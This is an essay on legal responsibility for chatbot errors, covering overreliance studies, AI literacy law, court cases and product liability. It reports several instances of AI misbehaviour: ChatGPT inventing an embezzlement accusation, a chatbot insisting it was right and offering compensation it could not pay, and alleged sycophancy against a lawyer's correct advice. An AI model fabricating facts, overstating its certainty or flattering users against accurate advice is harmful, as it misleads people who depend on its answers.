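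A correction aimed at the article itself did reduce its influence. It told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. In a direct comparison, the correction was not clearly better than the general explanation, but when people received both, the researchers could no longer detect any influence from the article. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who had only the general explanation may not have known enough economics to find the flaws. The tenant would have the same difficulty if a banner told her that AI makes mistakes but not which part of the answer was wrong.

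Blanchard and colleagues describe other aids, with mixed results:

| Aid | What happened |
|---|---|
| Links to sources | People relied less on wrong answers |
| An explanation of the answer | People relied more on right and wrong answers alike |
| Explanations worded to match the model's internal confidence | People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones |
| A description of where the system tends to fail | People found more errors, in three types of task |
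| A permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied the answer | People sometimes relied less on wrong answers, but generally became no better at deciding when to rely on the AI |

Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check, whereas a link reduces the work of checking. This is awkward because an explanation seems like what a careful user should ask for. A link to official guidance headed "England" might be enough for the tenant, though a link to the statute itself might only reassure her.

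Users seem to prefer instructions to warnings. Kelley and colleagues surveyed people about possible on-screen messages, and respondents liked phrases such as "Double-check for accuracy!" and disliked reminders that AI makes mistakes. The survey recorded opinions and did not test whether people would follow the instructions. There is also no room in such a short message to explain how to check.

### Who has to teach

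The European Union has put a duty to promote AI literacy into law. Article 4 of its AI Act, which began to apply on 2 February 2025, originally required providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate or use the systems on their behalf, such as contractors. Providers are, broadly, the developers that put AI systems on the market. Organisations had to consider what these people already knew, how they would use the system and whom it would affect. The article did not prescribe a syllabus or an exam.

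Article 4 does not bind private individuals, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity. The tenant therefore has no legal duty to become AI-literate, and the article does not require anyone to teach her. If her landlord's letting agency used a chatbot to answer tenants' questions, the original Article 4 required the agency to train its staff, but not the tenants.

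In November 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening the article in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. Organisations would no longer have a direct duty to ensure literacy, and the Commission and the member states would instead encourage them to train their staff. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then negotiated over the changes, so employers should check the current consolidated text for their exact duty. Employers could lose a legal reason to train their staff, but the change would make little difference to the tenant, because neither the original article nor the Commission's proposal requires anyone to teach her.

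Public programmes reach some people whom employers do not. The OECD and the European Commission published a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools in May 2025. The US Department of Labor issued a framework in February 2026 for training workers and jobseekers, including in how to evaluate AI output. Both frameworks guide course designers, and neither entitles anyone to take a course. Retired people are unlikely to encounter either.

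Voluntary courses may also miss the people who need them most. Blanchard and colleagues cite research that found consumers with less AI literacy are more receptive to AI because they are more likely to see it as magical. People who see chatbots that way have little reason to sign up for a class on their faults.

Developers could reach all their users, and they know best how their current models fail. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a score of 85% on a standard test means little to an everyday user, and proposes simple summaries of how well a system can be expected to perform. A notice that a chatbot often confuses the laws of England and Wales would help the tenant more than such a score, and she could read it in a few seconds.

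### A duty to learn without a duty to teach

People sometimes have a duty to learn even though nobody has to teach them for free. In Britain, anyone who wants to drive alone must first pass a test, and most people pay for their own lessons. Users may likewise have a duty to learn about AI even if nobody has given them a course.

But the government publishes the rules that learner drivers have to learn, instructors know how to teach them, and a test shows when learners are good enough. AI literacy has no agreed minimum, so a user who took a course couldn't tell whether they had learned enough. The trials also give little reason to think that a typical course would enable them to catch a plausible error in an unfamiliar subject. Drivers can also kill other people, which justifies demanding more of them than of someone who asks a chatbot about their own lease.

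A duty to learn is easier to defend when the lesson is short and people have had a real chance to learn it. Most people already know that AI makes mistakes, and the rest can fairly be expected to learn this from a sentence they see every time they use a chatbot. It would be unreasonable to expect users to know a particular model's failure patterns if its developer has never published them.

The results for doctors limit how much alertness anyone can demand of users. If physicians with 20 hours of AI training accept wrong diagnoses, it makes little sense to call a layperson careless for not suspecting that a medical answer was wrong. A common failing can still be negligent, so the doctors may have been careless too if they had a practical way to find the error. But their carelessness would not establish what a patient without their training or resources should have done.

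Requiring a particular action is fairer than requiring suspicion. Lawyers do not have to sense which citations are false, because they must open every case. Similarly, a tenant could make it a rule to ask the council or a housing charity to confirm any deadline for leaving her home, however convincing the chatbot's answer seemed. She could learn the rule in seconds, and it would work even if months of correct answers had made her less attentive. Someone would still need to tell her the rule before the deadline passed, and the chatbot's developer could include it in the answer.

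## Is an ordinary person entitled to believe a chatbot?

People are usually entitled to believe a company's chatbot when it explains the company's own rules. They are less entitled to believe a general-purpose chatbot that comes with warnings about mistakes, although nobody had proved any loss in the best-known cases involving these chatbots. A warning is evidence of what users knew, but it is a poor reason to make them bear a loss if they had no practical way to act on the warning.

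### Who seems to be speaking

Reliance on a statement is reasonable if a sensible person in the same position would also have trusted it. Someone who loses money because of a careless false statement can often claim compensation from whoever made it, but only if their reliance was reasonable. Unreasonable reliance defeats the claim, whereas contributory negligence (the claimant's own carelessness) usually only reduces the compensation.

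Whether it is reasonable to believe a claim depends as much on who makes it as on what it says. If a stranger at a bus stop says that a museum is free on Sundays, a sensible person checks before making a long trip, but few people would check if the museum's ticket office said so, because the museum sets its own prices. English law has taken this into account since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), in which an advertising agency lost money after a bank vouched for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords said that people who give information can be liable for carelessness if they take responsibility for it and should know that somebody will rely on it. The bank was not liable because it had given its reference "without responsibility".

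The same chatbot software can appear under different organisations' names. Suppose the tenant in Cardiff had got the same English deadline, in the same words, from a chatbot on the city council's website. She would have had a much better reason to believe it, since the council deals with Welsh housing every day and chose to put the chatbot there. Yet both chatbots might run on the same model and be equally likely to be wrong.

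### An airline's own chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought return flights from Vancouver to Toronto for about C$1,640 and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer linked the words "bereavement fares" to a page that stated this policy correctly.

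In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the site, but it did not explain why customers should double-check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

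This was generous to Moffatt, because following the link would have taken about a minute. At $20 an hour, that minute is worth about 33 cents, so under Judge Learned Hand's formula he should have followed it if the chance that the chatbot had the rule wrong was more than about 1 in 2,000. The tribunal instead asked whether Moffatt had any reason to trust the page more than the chatbot, and found that he had none.

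Courts have long been reluctant to excuse a false statement because the person who relied on it could have checked it. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor exaggerated the income of his practice to a buyer. The Court of Appeal let the buyer out of the deal even though he could have discovered the truth from papers the solicitor offered to show him. The same approach suits company chatbots, because if customers had to check every answer against the small print, a company could profit from a chatbot that promised more than the small print allowed.

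The decision has limits as a precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and Air Canada defended itself poorly. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. The conversation took place 19 days before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used generative AI. Nobody seems to have argued that a warning on the screen should have made Moffatt cautious.

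### A journalist who knew better

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington State. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he pasted parts of the group's complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but when he tried several more times, it produced a summary anyway, stating that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

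The accusation was made up. The ABA Journal reports that Riehl worked this out within about an hour and a half and never published the accusation. Walters still sued OpenAI for defamation, which means harming someone's reputation with a false statement.

Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, and he admitted that he had suffered no damage. She also held that ChatGPT's output was not defamatory, because Georgia law requires that people could reasonably take a statement as describing actual facts, and a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have done so. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her finding that Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses" and had seen repeated disclaimers.

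Some of those disclaimers were general. OpenAI said in a court filing that a line below the text box read, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." In its terms, OpenAI told users to verify the output and take "ultimate responsibility" for it. Other warnings were specific to Riehl's request. *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025) notes that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not open the link and had no information about the period when the foundation filed the case. Anyone who reads that has a specific reason to distrust the summary that follows.

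Riehl also had a copy of the complaint and sat on the foundation's board, so he was unusually well placed to spot the error. The judge did not have to decide what someone without those advantages should have believed. She also did not decide whether a user who loses money by trusting ChatGPT is solely responsible for the loss, because the plaintiff was the subject of the false statement, not its reader.

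Goldman considers the lawsuit too weak to settle much, and points out that defamation suits of this kind would be pointless if general disclaimers were enough to defeat them. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that, as AI becomes more accurate and trusted, courts will keep giving disclaimers the same weight. That doubt is well founded because people become less watchful when a system is usually right.

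### A chatbot that promised compensation

China's first case about an AI hallucination began in June 2025, when a user called Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about admissions to a university and it gave him false information about one of the university's campuses. When he objected, it insisted that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's official information, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

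Liang lost, and neither side appealed. The court held that the promise of compensation did not bind the company, because an AI system has no legal standing to make promises and the company had not used it to make one. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that the court also found that Liang had not reasonably relied on the promise. It is fair to expect users to know not to rely on such a promise. A sensible person would be suspicious if a shop assistant offered them $14,000 over a disputed price, and they have no more reason to trust that offer from a chatbot.

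As for the false information about the campus, the court decided that under Chinese law the chatbot was a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove that the company was at fault, not just that the chatbot had made an error. The company had taken the industry's usual measures to improve accuracy, such as having the system retrieve documents before answering. It had also put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places on the screen. The Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报 adds in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) that Liang offered no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply or spent money because of the error. The court also found that the information had not materially affected his decisions.

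The notices helped the company, but the court did not treat a general notice as enough for every question. It said that when important interests such as a user's personal safety or property are at stake, the provider must give a direct warning at the right moment. A tenant's question about losing her home could well call for such a warning.

A judge of the court told the public in the same newspaper never to trust AI blindly and to verify its answers in several ways. This is good advice, but it demands more of users than the court did in its judgment. The court did not find that Liang had been careless, and he had done what the judge recommends by looking up the university's own information.

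### Google's AI summaries in Munich

The most important new ruling of 2026, made by a Munich regional court on 28 May, rejected the argument that users should check AI answers. Google often places an AI-written summary above its search results. When somebody searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", the summary linked the business to fraud and subscription traps because Google's software had mixed it up with other companies. Neither side disputed that Google's search box suggested this search to people who typed the publisher's name (LG München I, 2026).

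Each of Google's summaries carried the label "AI overview" and linked to its sources. Google argued that readers could follow the links and already knew not to trust AI blindly. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the judges disagreed. They considered the overview a complete statement that people could understand without opening anything else, and found that nothing in it told readers it might be unreliable. Because the software had combined the sources into new claims in its own words, the court treated those claims as Google's and ordered the company to stop making them. Google said it would appeal.

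Four days later a Berlin court took a different view in a dispute about trademarks and unfair competition. It said that users understand such summaries to be drawn from other people's websites, and declined to treat them as the search company's own commercial statements. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin approach because the summaries depend on outside sources. That reasoning fits an accurate summary, but it fits the Munich summary poorly because none of the sources contained its central claim. Readers who accepted that claim were relying on Google's software, since no website had made it.

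The Munich ruling also contrasts with the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that English courts are unlikely to treat a developer as "making a statement" to its chatbot's users. Two courts could therefore disagree about whether similar AI output counts as anyone's statement.

### Do the decisions conflict?

They conflict less than their results suggest.

| Case | Who complained | Notice about errors | Loss |
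|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | The user | None mentioned | C$650.88 |
| *Walters* | The person described | General and specific | None |
| Hangzhou | The user | General, in several places | None proved |
| Munich | The companies described | An "AI overview" label, with links | Not needed for an order to stop |

Moffatt lost money by trusting a company's chatbot about the company's own policy, while Liang trusted a general chatbot about somebody else's campus and could not prove any loss. The Canadian tribunal and the Hangzhou court might each have reached the same result in the other's case. Their rulings differ in that Air Canada had to honour, in effect, a refund that its chatbot had wrongly offered, while the Chinese company did not have to honour its chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan in compensation for a wrong answer. But airlines do give refunds, whereas companies rarely pay that much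 for a chatbot's mistake.

*Walters* and the Munich case are harder to reconcile. In both, a company's software made false accusations, and the company replied that readers knew AI makes mistakes. Part of the difference is that Walters wanted money for a statement that one well-informed reader had disbelieved, while the publishers in the Munich case wanted Google to stop showing an accusation to anyone who made the search. German courts can order that without finding that the company was careless. But the courts also disagreed about how much general knowledge of AI's faults counts. Judge Cason gave it weight, though she could also rely on specific warnings, while the Munich judges gave it almost none.

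None of these courts has decided a case like the tenant's, in which an ordinary user sees only a general notice, believes a general-purpose chatbot's plausible answer and suffers a serious loss.

### What users agree to

Developers try to settle the matter in advance through their terms of service, the contract people accept when they open an account. For *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), pairs of researchers read the November 2025 consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT. None of the six promised accuracy, and none clearly described what the service does. All six made users solely responsible for keeping the output within the provider's rules, and liable for it, particularly if it led other people to complain.

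None of them explained how a user could control that liability. The output depends on the user's question, the model, and hidden instructions that the company adds. Someone who asks for a short biography of a local councillor cannot tell whether the model will invent a criminal record. Pandit and colleagues observe that if it does, the user can only reword the question and hope for a better answer.

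Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, found a similar pattern in 14 policy documents covering nine AI tools for programmers. OpenAI's terms required users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". Anthropic's stated in capital letters that people used its services solely at their own risk, and limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the customer had paid. Some companies also required users to cover the company's losses if the user's activity led to a claim. Treude points out that the products rarely display these duties, so a programmer might see them only when creating an account.

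Programmers can at least test code before using it. The tenant may have agreed to check the chatbot's answer for accuracy, but she probably needed to ask because she couldn't check it herself.

### The limits on such terms

Under the European Union's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides to the consumer's disadvantage. Pandit and colleagues argue that chatbot terms may fail this test because they give users responsibilities that users cannot fulfil. The argument is plausible for the clauses on liability, but they did not test it in court.

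A second EU directive, on digital content and services, requires a service to have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect, taking the company's advertising into account. It also covers many free services that collect personal data. A company can depart from this standard only if it tells the consumer specifically which feature falls short and the consumer separately accepts that, so a disclaimer within the general terms would not be enough. But it is unclear how much accuracy people can reasonably expect of a chatbot, and the directive's own remedies are repair, a lower price or cancellation, which would not make up for a loss as large as someone's home.

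British consumer law has a similar fairness test, and businesses cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. The closest precedent on advice is *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989). Mrs Smith bought a modest house after a surveyor, working for her mortgage lender, reported that it needed no essential repairs. He had missed that the chimney was unsupported because the chimney breasts below it had been removed, and it later fell through the roof. The paperwork disclaimed all responsibility and said she should get independent advice. The House of Lords held that the disclaimer was unreasonable and that she was entitled to compensation.

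Lord Griffiths judged such a disclaimer by asking whether the two sides had equal bargaining power, whether the buyer could practicably have got advice elsewhere, how difficult the task was, and who could best bear the loss. The first two questions favour a tenant who cannot afford a solicitor. The third favours a developer, because noticing a missing chimney breast is much easier than answering questions on every subject. The surveyor also knew that a particular buyer, who had paid for his report, would probably rely on it. The case would therefore help a customer who pays for a specialised legal chatbot more than someone who uses a free general one.

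Striking out an unfair term removes a defence but does not create a claim, so the tenant would still have to prove that the developer owed her a duty. The disclaimer may also count against her as evidence, because a court that refuses to enforce "use at your own risk" as a contract term can still find that she read the words and knew the chatbot might be wrong.

### Does "AI can make mistakes" shift responsibility?

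The best argument for such a notice is that it is true, brief and visible whenever people use the product. Adults routinely accept known risks for something cheap and useful. Users also know what they plan to do with an answer, which the developer often cannot know. Someone who asks for the boiling point of a solvent may need it for a crossword or to distil alcohol.

A notice that a chatbot may be wrong can fairly shift responsibility to users when they can act on it. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether a pharmacy is open on Christmas Day, drives there and finds it closed. He had been told the answer might be wrong and could have phoned the pharmacy, so the wasted trip is his own fault.

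But a notice that appears under every answer, though true, cannot help users decide which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong. If they all carry the same notice, a user has to check all 1,000 to find the 20 errors. If the developer instead puts a warning on only the 100 riskiest answers, and those include 16 of the errors, a user can find most of the errors with a tenth of the work. General notices have also done poorly in experiments, as described earlier.

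Companies weaken their own notices when they promote the same product as a dependable assistant. Pandit and colleagues note that developers advertise chatbots for specific uses, which leads consumers to assume the chatbots were designed for those uses. OpenAI told the court in *Walters* that there was "near universal consensus" that responsible users check facts before using or sharing output. But a person who checked every answer would save little time, and saving time is a large part of what these companies sell.

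Many people also have no practical way to check what a chatbot tells them. English law addresses this problem for dangerous buildings. Under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, a warning protects the occupier only if it was enough to enable the visitor to be reasonably safe. A sign beside a wet staircase that directs visitors to the lift is usually enough, but a sign at the front door warning that floors may be slippery probably is not, particularly if the staircase is the only way up.

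The Act does not apply to chatbots, but its test is the right one morally. The warning "AI can make mistakes" would not have enabled the tenant to protect herself, because it did not mention Wales or anyone who could confirm the deadline. If the answer had included a warning that the rules differ in Wales and that the housing charity Shelter Cymru could confirm the date for free, and she had ignored it, she would have borne much more of the responsibility.

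### New York's bill on professional advice

A bill in New York would stop companies from relying on such notices for some kinds of advice. AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* explains that Senate Bill S7263 would prohibit organisations from letting their chatbots give substantive guidance that would count as practising a profession without a licence if a person gave it. The professions include medicine, law, dentistry, psychology and social work. Users could sue for harm. The operator would have to tell users conspicuously that they were dealing with AI, but according to the law firm Dechert, this notice would not remove the operator's liability.

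The bill is not law. The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026) records that a Senate committee approved it on 25 February 2026. It reached the Senate floor in March but did not get a final vote. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists it as pending in the Senate Rules Committee, which received it on 5 June. Unless both houses pass it before the 2025–2026 session ends, its supporters will have to start again. Lawmakers were willing to regulate chatbots in other ways. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that they gave final approval to a bill restricting chatbots for children on 5 June.

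Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, presents S7263 as a measure against chatbots that claim to be doctors or lawyers. Liability is easy to justify in those cases, because a false claim to a licence gives people a strong reason to rely on the advice. But the ban that AGG describes depends on what the chatbot advises, and could cover one that never claims to be a lawyer.

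How far it would reach depends on what counts as practising law. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a do-it-yourself book of legal forms, because the author was not advising any particular person. A chatbot that explains eviction in general terms resembles the book, while one that reads a tenant's notice and tells her when she must leave is much closer to doing a lawyer's job.

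Under the bill, a New York tenant who lost her home because a chatbot gave her the wrong deadline could sue its operator, even if a notice about AI had been on the screen throughout. But the operator's safest response would be to block questions like hers. That would protect tenants from wrong answers but also deprive them of correct ones, which matters most to those who cannot get help from a lawyer or a charity.

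## What must developers do before they can rely on users' care?

Before developers rely on users to catch errors, they should prevent the errors they reasonably can and make the rest easier to notice. A general warning should come last. Safety law has long imposed this order on makers of machines, and the European Union is about to extend product liability to software, including AI. American courts have not yet settled how far a chatbot's developer must protect people who use it carelessly.

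### How product liability differs from negligence

Unlike a negligence claim, which is about how somebody behaved, a product liability claim is about whether a product was safe enough. If the lid of a pressure cooker flies off and burns the cook, she has to prove that the cooker was defective and that the defect burned her, but she doesn't have to show that anyone made a mistake. This is a form of strict liability. It does not cover every injury, since a kitchen knife is not defective just because it can cut someone.

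In American law, a product can be defective because it was made incorrectly, its design is unsafe, or it lacks an adequate warning. An invented citation looks most like a design problem, because the software that produced it was working as built. In many states, someone suing over a design must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. This makes the claim fairly similar to negligence, because the court has to weigh the costs and benefits of the maker's choice.

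Strict liability could help with Selbst's worry that injured people will get nothing when neither the user nor the developer was careless. But it helps only if the law treats a wrong answer as a defect in a product, which is uncertain in both the United States and Europe.

### Design first, warnings last

Safety engineers usually try to remove a hazard by design, then guard against what they cannot remove, and finally warn people about the remaining danger. A paper shredder manufacturer can make the slot too narrow for a child's fingers, add a switch that stops the blades when someone lifts the lid, and print a warning about loose ties. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires manufacturers to follow this order. The EU's AI Act sets a similar order for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but most everyday chatbot use falls outside that category.

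American courts have reasoned similarly. In *Uloth v. City Tank Corp.* (1978), which involved a worker injured by a garbage truck's compacting panel, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that manufacturers could not meet their whole responsibility to workers just by warning them. It pointed out that a warning does not prevent injuries caused by a moment's inattention or forgetfulness.

A guard protects users whether they are tired or alert, but a warning works only if people notice it, understand it, remember it and can act on it. Chatbot warnings have often failed because users could not act on them. Preferring guards to warnings has limits, because some hazards are inseparable from what makes a product useful. A kitchen knife has to be sharp, and a chatbot that answered only when it was certain would answer very little.

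Makers must also plan for people who don't follow the instructions. The Machinery Directive defines foreseeable misuse as use not intended in the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". In *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway* (1962), a 14-month-old baby died after drinking furniture polish. The label mentioned in small print that swallowing it was dangerous, but a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the makers, who should have expected people to keep the polish in homes with small children.

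Believing a chatbot without checking is much more predictable than drinking polish. Many people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues said they rarely or never check. A developer therefore can't claim that this carelessness was unexpected, though it can still argue that one of these people was careless.

### What this means for invented citations

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, the law professor Eugene Volokh compares chatbots that defame people to products with design defects. He suggests that a developer might be negligent if its software does not check that the quotations it produces exist. Legal citations suit this kind of check even better, because every real case has a name, a court and a date to look up.

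| Precaution | What the product does | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Looks up each case and leaves out or marks any it cannot find | Look for the marked cases elsewhere, or drop them |
| Guard against it | Links to each judgment and displays the passage it relies on | Read the passage and judge whether it fits |
| Give a specific warning | Displays a note that the lookup did not test what the case means | Read the judgment |
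| Give a general warning | Displays "AI can make mistakes" under every answer | Everything |

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot generates 1,000 false citations in a month. If the developer uses a lookup that catches 95% of them, 50 reach users. If the developer instead relies on a footnote that persuades one user in five to check, 800 go undetected. With both, 40 go undetected, so the footnote adds little once the lookup is in place.

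Free databases such as CourtListener are incomplete, so a product that looked up every case and deleted those it could not find would remove some real ones. That is a reason to mark missing cases instead of deleting them. A lookup also would not catch a real case that the chatbot has misdescribed, so users would still need the link and the passage.

The best precaution for the tenant in Cardiff is for the chatbot to ask which part of the UK she lives in before giving her a deadline. It could then avoid the error even if she doesn't know that Wales has its own housing law. Full Fact has now documented the problem, so developers can hardly call it unforeseeable.

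### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules. Developers update chatbots often, so existing chatbots could quickly come under the new rules.

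The directive counts software as a product, even if the developer gives it away as part of a business. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is supplied outside any commercial activity. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company that puts its own name on a product and presents itself as the maker also counts as a manufacturer. A pharmacy chain that offered another company's chatbot under its own brand could therefore also be liable for injuries.

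A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

- how the maker presents the product, with its labels and instructions;
- its reasonably foreseeable use;
- the effect of any ability to keep learning after release;
- the specific needs of the people it is meant for.

A warning is therefore relevant to whether a product is defective, but not decisive. The directive's preamble adds that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse caused by a lapse in concentration.

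Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be very hard for someone who cannot inspect the model. The directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such damage is typical of that defect.

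A further presumption covers claimants who still face excessive difficulty proving their case, for instance because the technology is so complex. They need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Suppose a woman falls ill after taking a dose that a chatbot recommended. She might have the saved conversation and her medical records but no way of finding out why the chatbot recommended it. The presumption could spare her that part of the proof, though the developer could try to rebut it.

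Courts may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, but they cannot reduce it because a third party was also to blame. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about crushing his mother's tablets and gets a wrong answer. His failure to ask a pharmacist could reduce his compensation if he took the tablets himself. It would not reduce his mother's claim against the developer if she took them, because she is not responsible for her adult son's actions.

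Developers cannot avoid this liability through their terms of service. A clause that puts the risk of using a chatbot on the user, or caps compensation at $100, would not affect an injured person's claim under the directive.

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) points out that the directive does not make a company that sells an AI agent liable for money the agent loses. A tenant in Dublin who lost her home because a chatbot gave her the wrong deadline would probably have no claim, since an eviction does not damage her property. A litigant fined by a court for citing invented cases would probably have no claim either.

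It is also unclear whether a wrong answer can make software defective. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that the false advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise says that information is not a product.

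A developer will compare its chatbot's answer to the newspaper column. The injured person can reply that the product is the software, whose function is to generate answers. This reply is stronger, because bad advice in a column doesn't make the newspaper a worse sheet of paper, but a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose has failed at its main function. Courts will have to choose between these views once cases arrive.

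Developers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would be difficult to use for hallucination, which researchers have studied for years, but it might succeed for some new behaviour of an agent. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft law leaves it out.

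### How many countries are ready

Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were far behind in August. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. The German parliament has since passed its law, according to the October press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

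People generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company if their country has not put it into law, although national courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can. A German and an Austrian with the same injury from the same chatbot may therefore have different rights for a while.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people whose claims depend on proving fault, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left. Members of the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to revive such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

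None of this helps the tenant in Cardiff, because the United Kingdom has left the EU. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that strict liability in the UK typically covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission is reviewing those rules.

### Two American lawsuits

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim against Nippon Life in January 2024 and signed away any further claim. A year later, her lawyer told her she could not reopen the case. According to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), the insurer alleges that she then uploaded her correspondence with the lawyer to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT said he had, so she dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings,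 one with a fabricated citation, in two lawsuits. Nippon puts its costs at $300,000, according to Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*.

Nippon sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago in March 2026, accusing it of interfering with the settlement, practising law without a licence and helping Dela Torre abuse the court process. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI asked the judge in May to end the case, arguing that Nippon should complain about the people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon replies that product liability law makes a company responsible for its tools. The case was still pending in October.

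Nippon's reply does not fit its own lawsuit very well. The claims Kalish describes are not product liability claims, and American courts usually do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. OpenAI also has a good point about Dela Torre. A qualified lawyer had told her that the settlement was final, which was a much more specific warning than any notice on a screen.

But her responsibility for the filings does not prove that OpenAI took reasonable precautions. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT took her side against accurate legal advice. Chatbots are known to agree with users too readily, and developers can reduce this tendency through training. A user who is already angry with her lawyer is particularly unlikely to correct for it herself.

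*Raine v. OpenAI* raises a different issue, the protection of vulnerable users. Adam Raine died by suicide in 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI in California that August, with claims including wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI responded that he had broken its terms of use and worked around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to support more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer said that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act.

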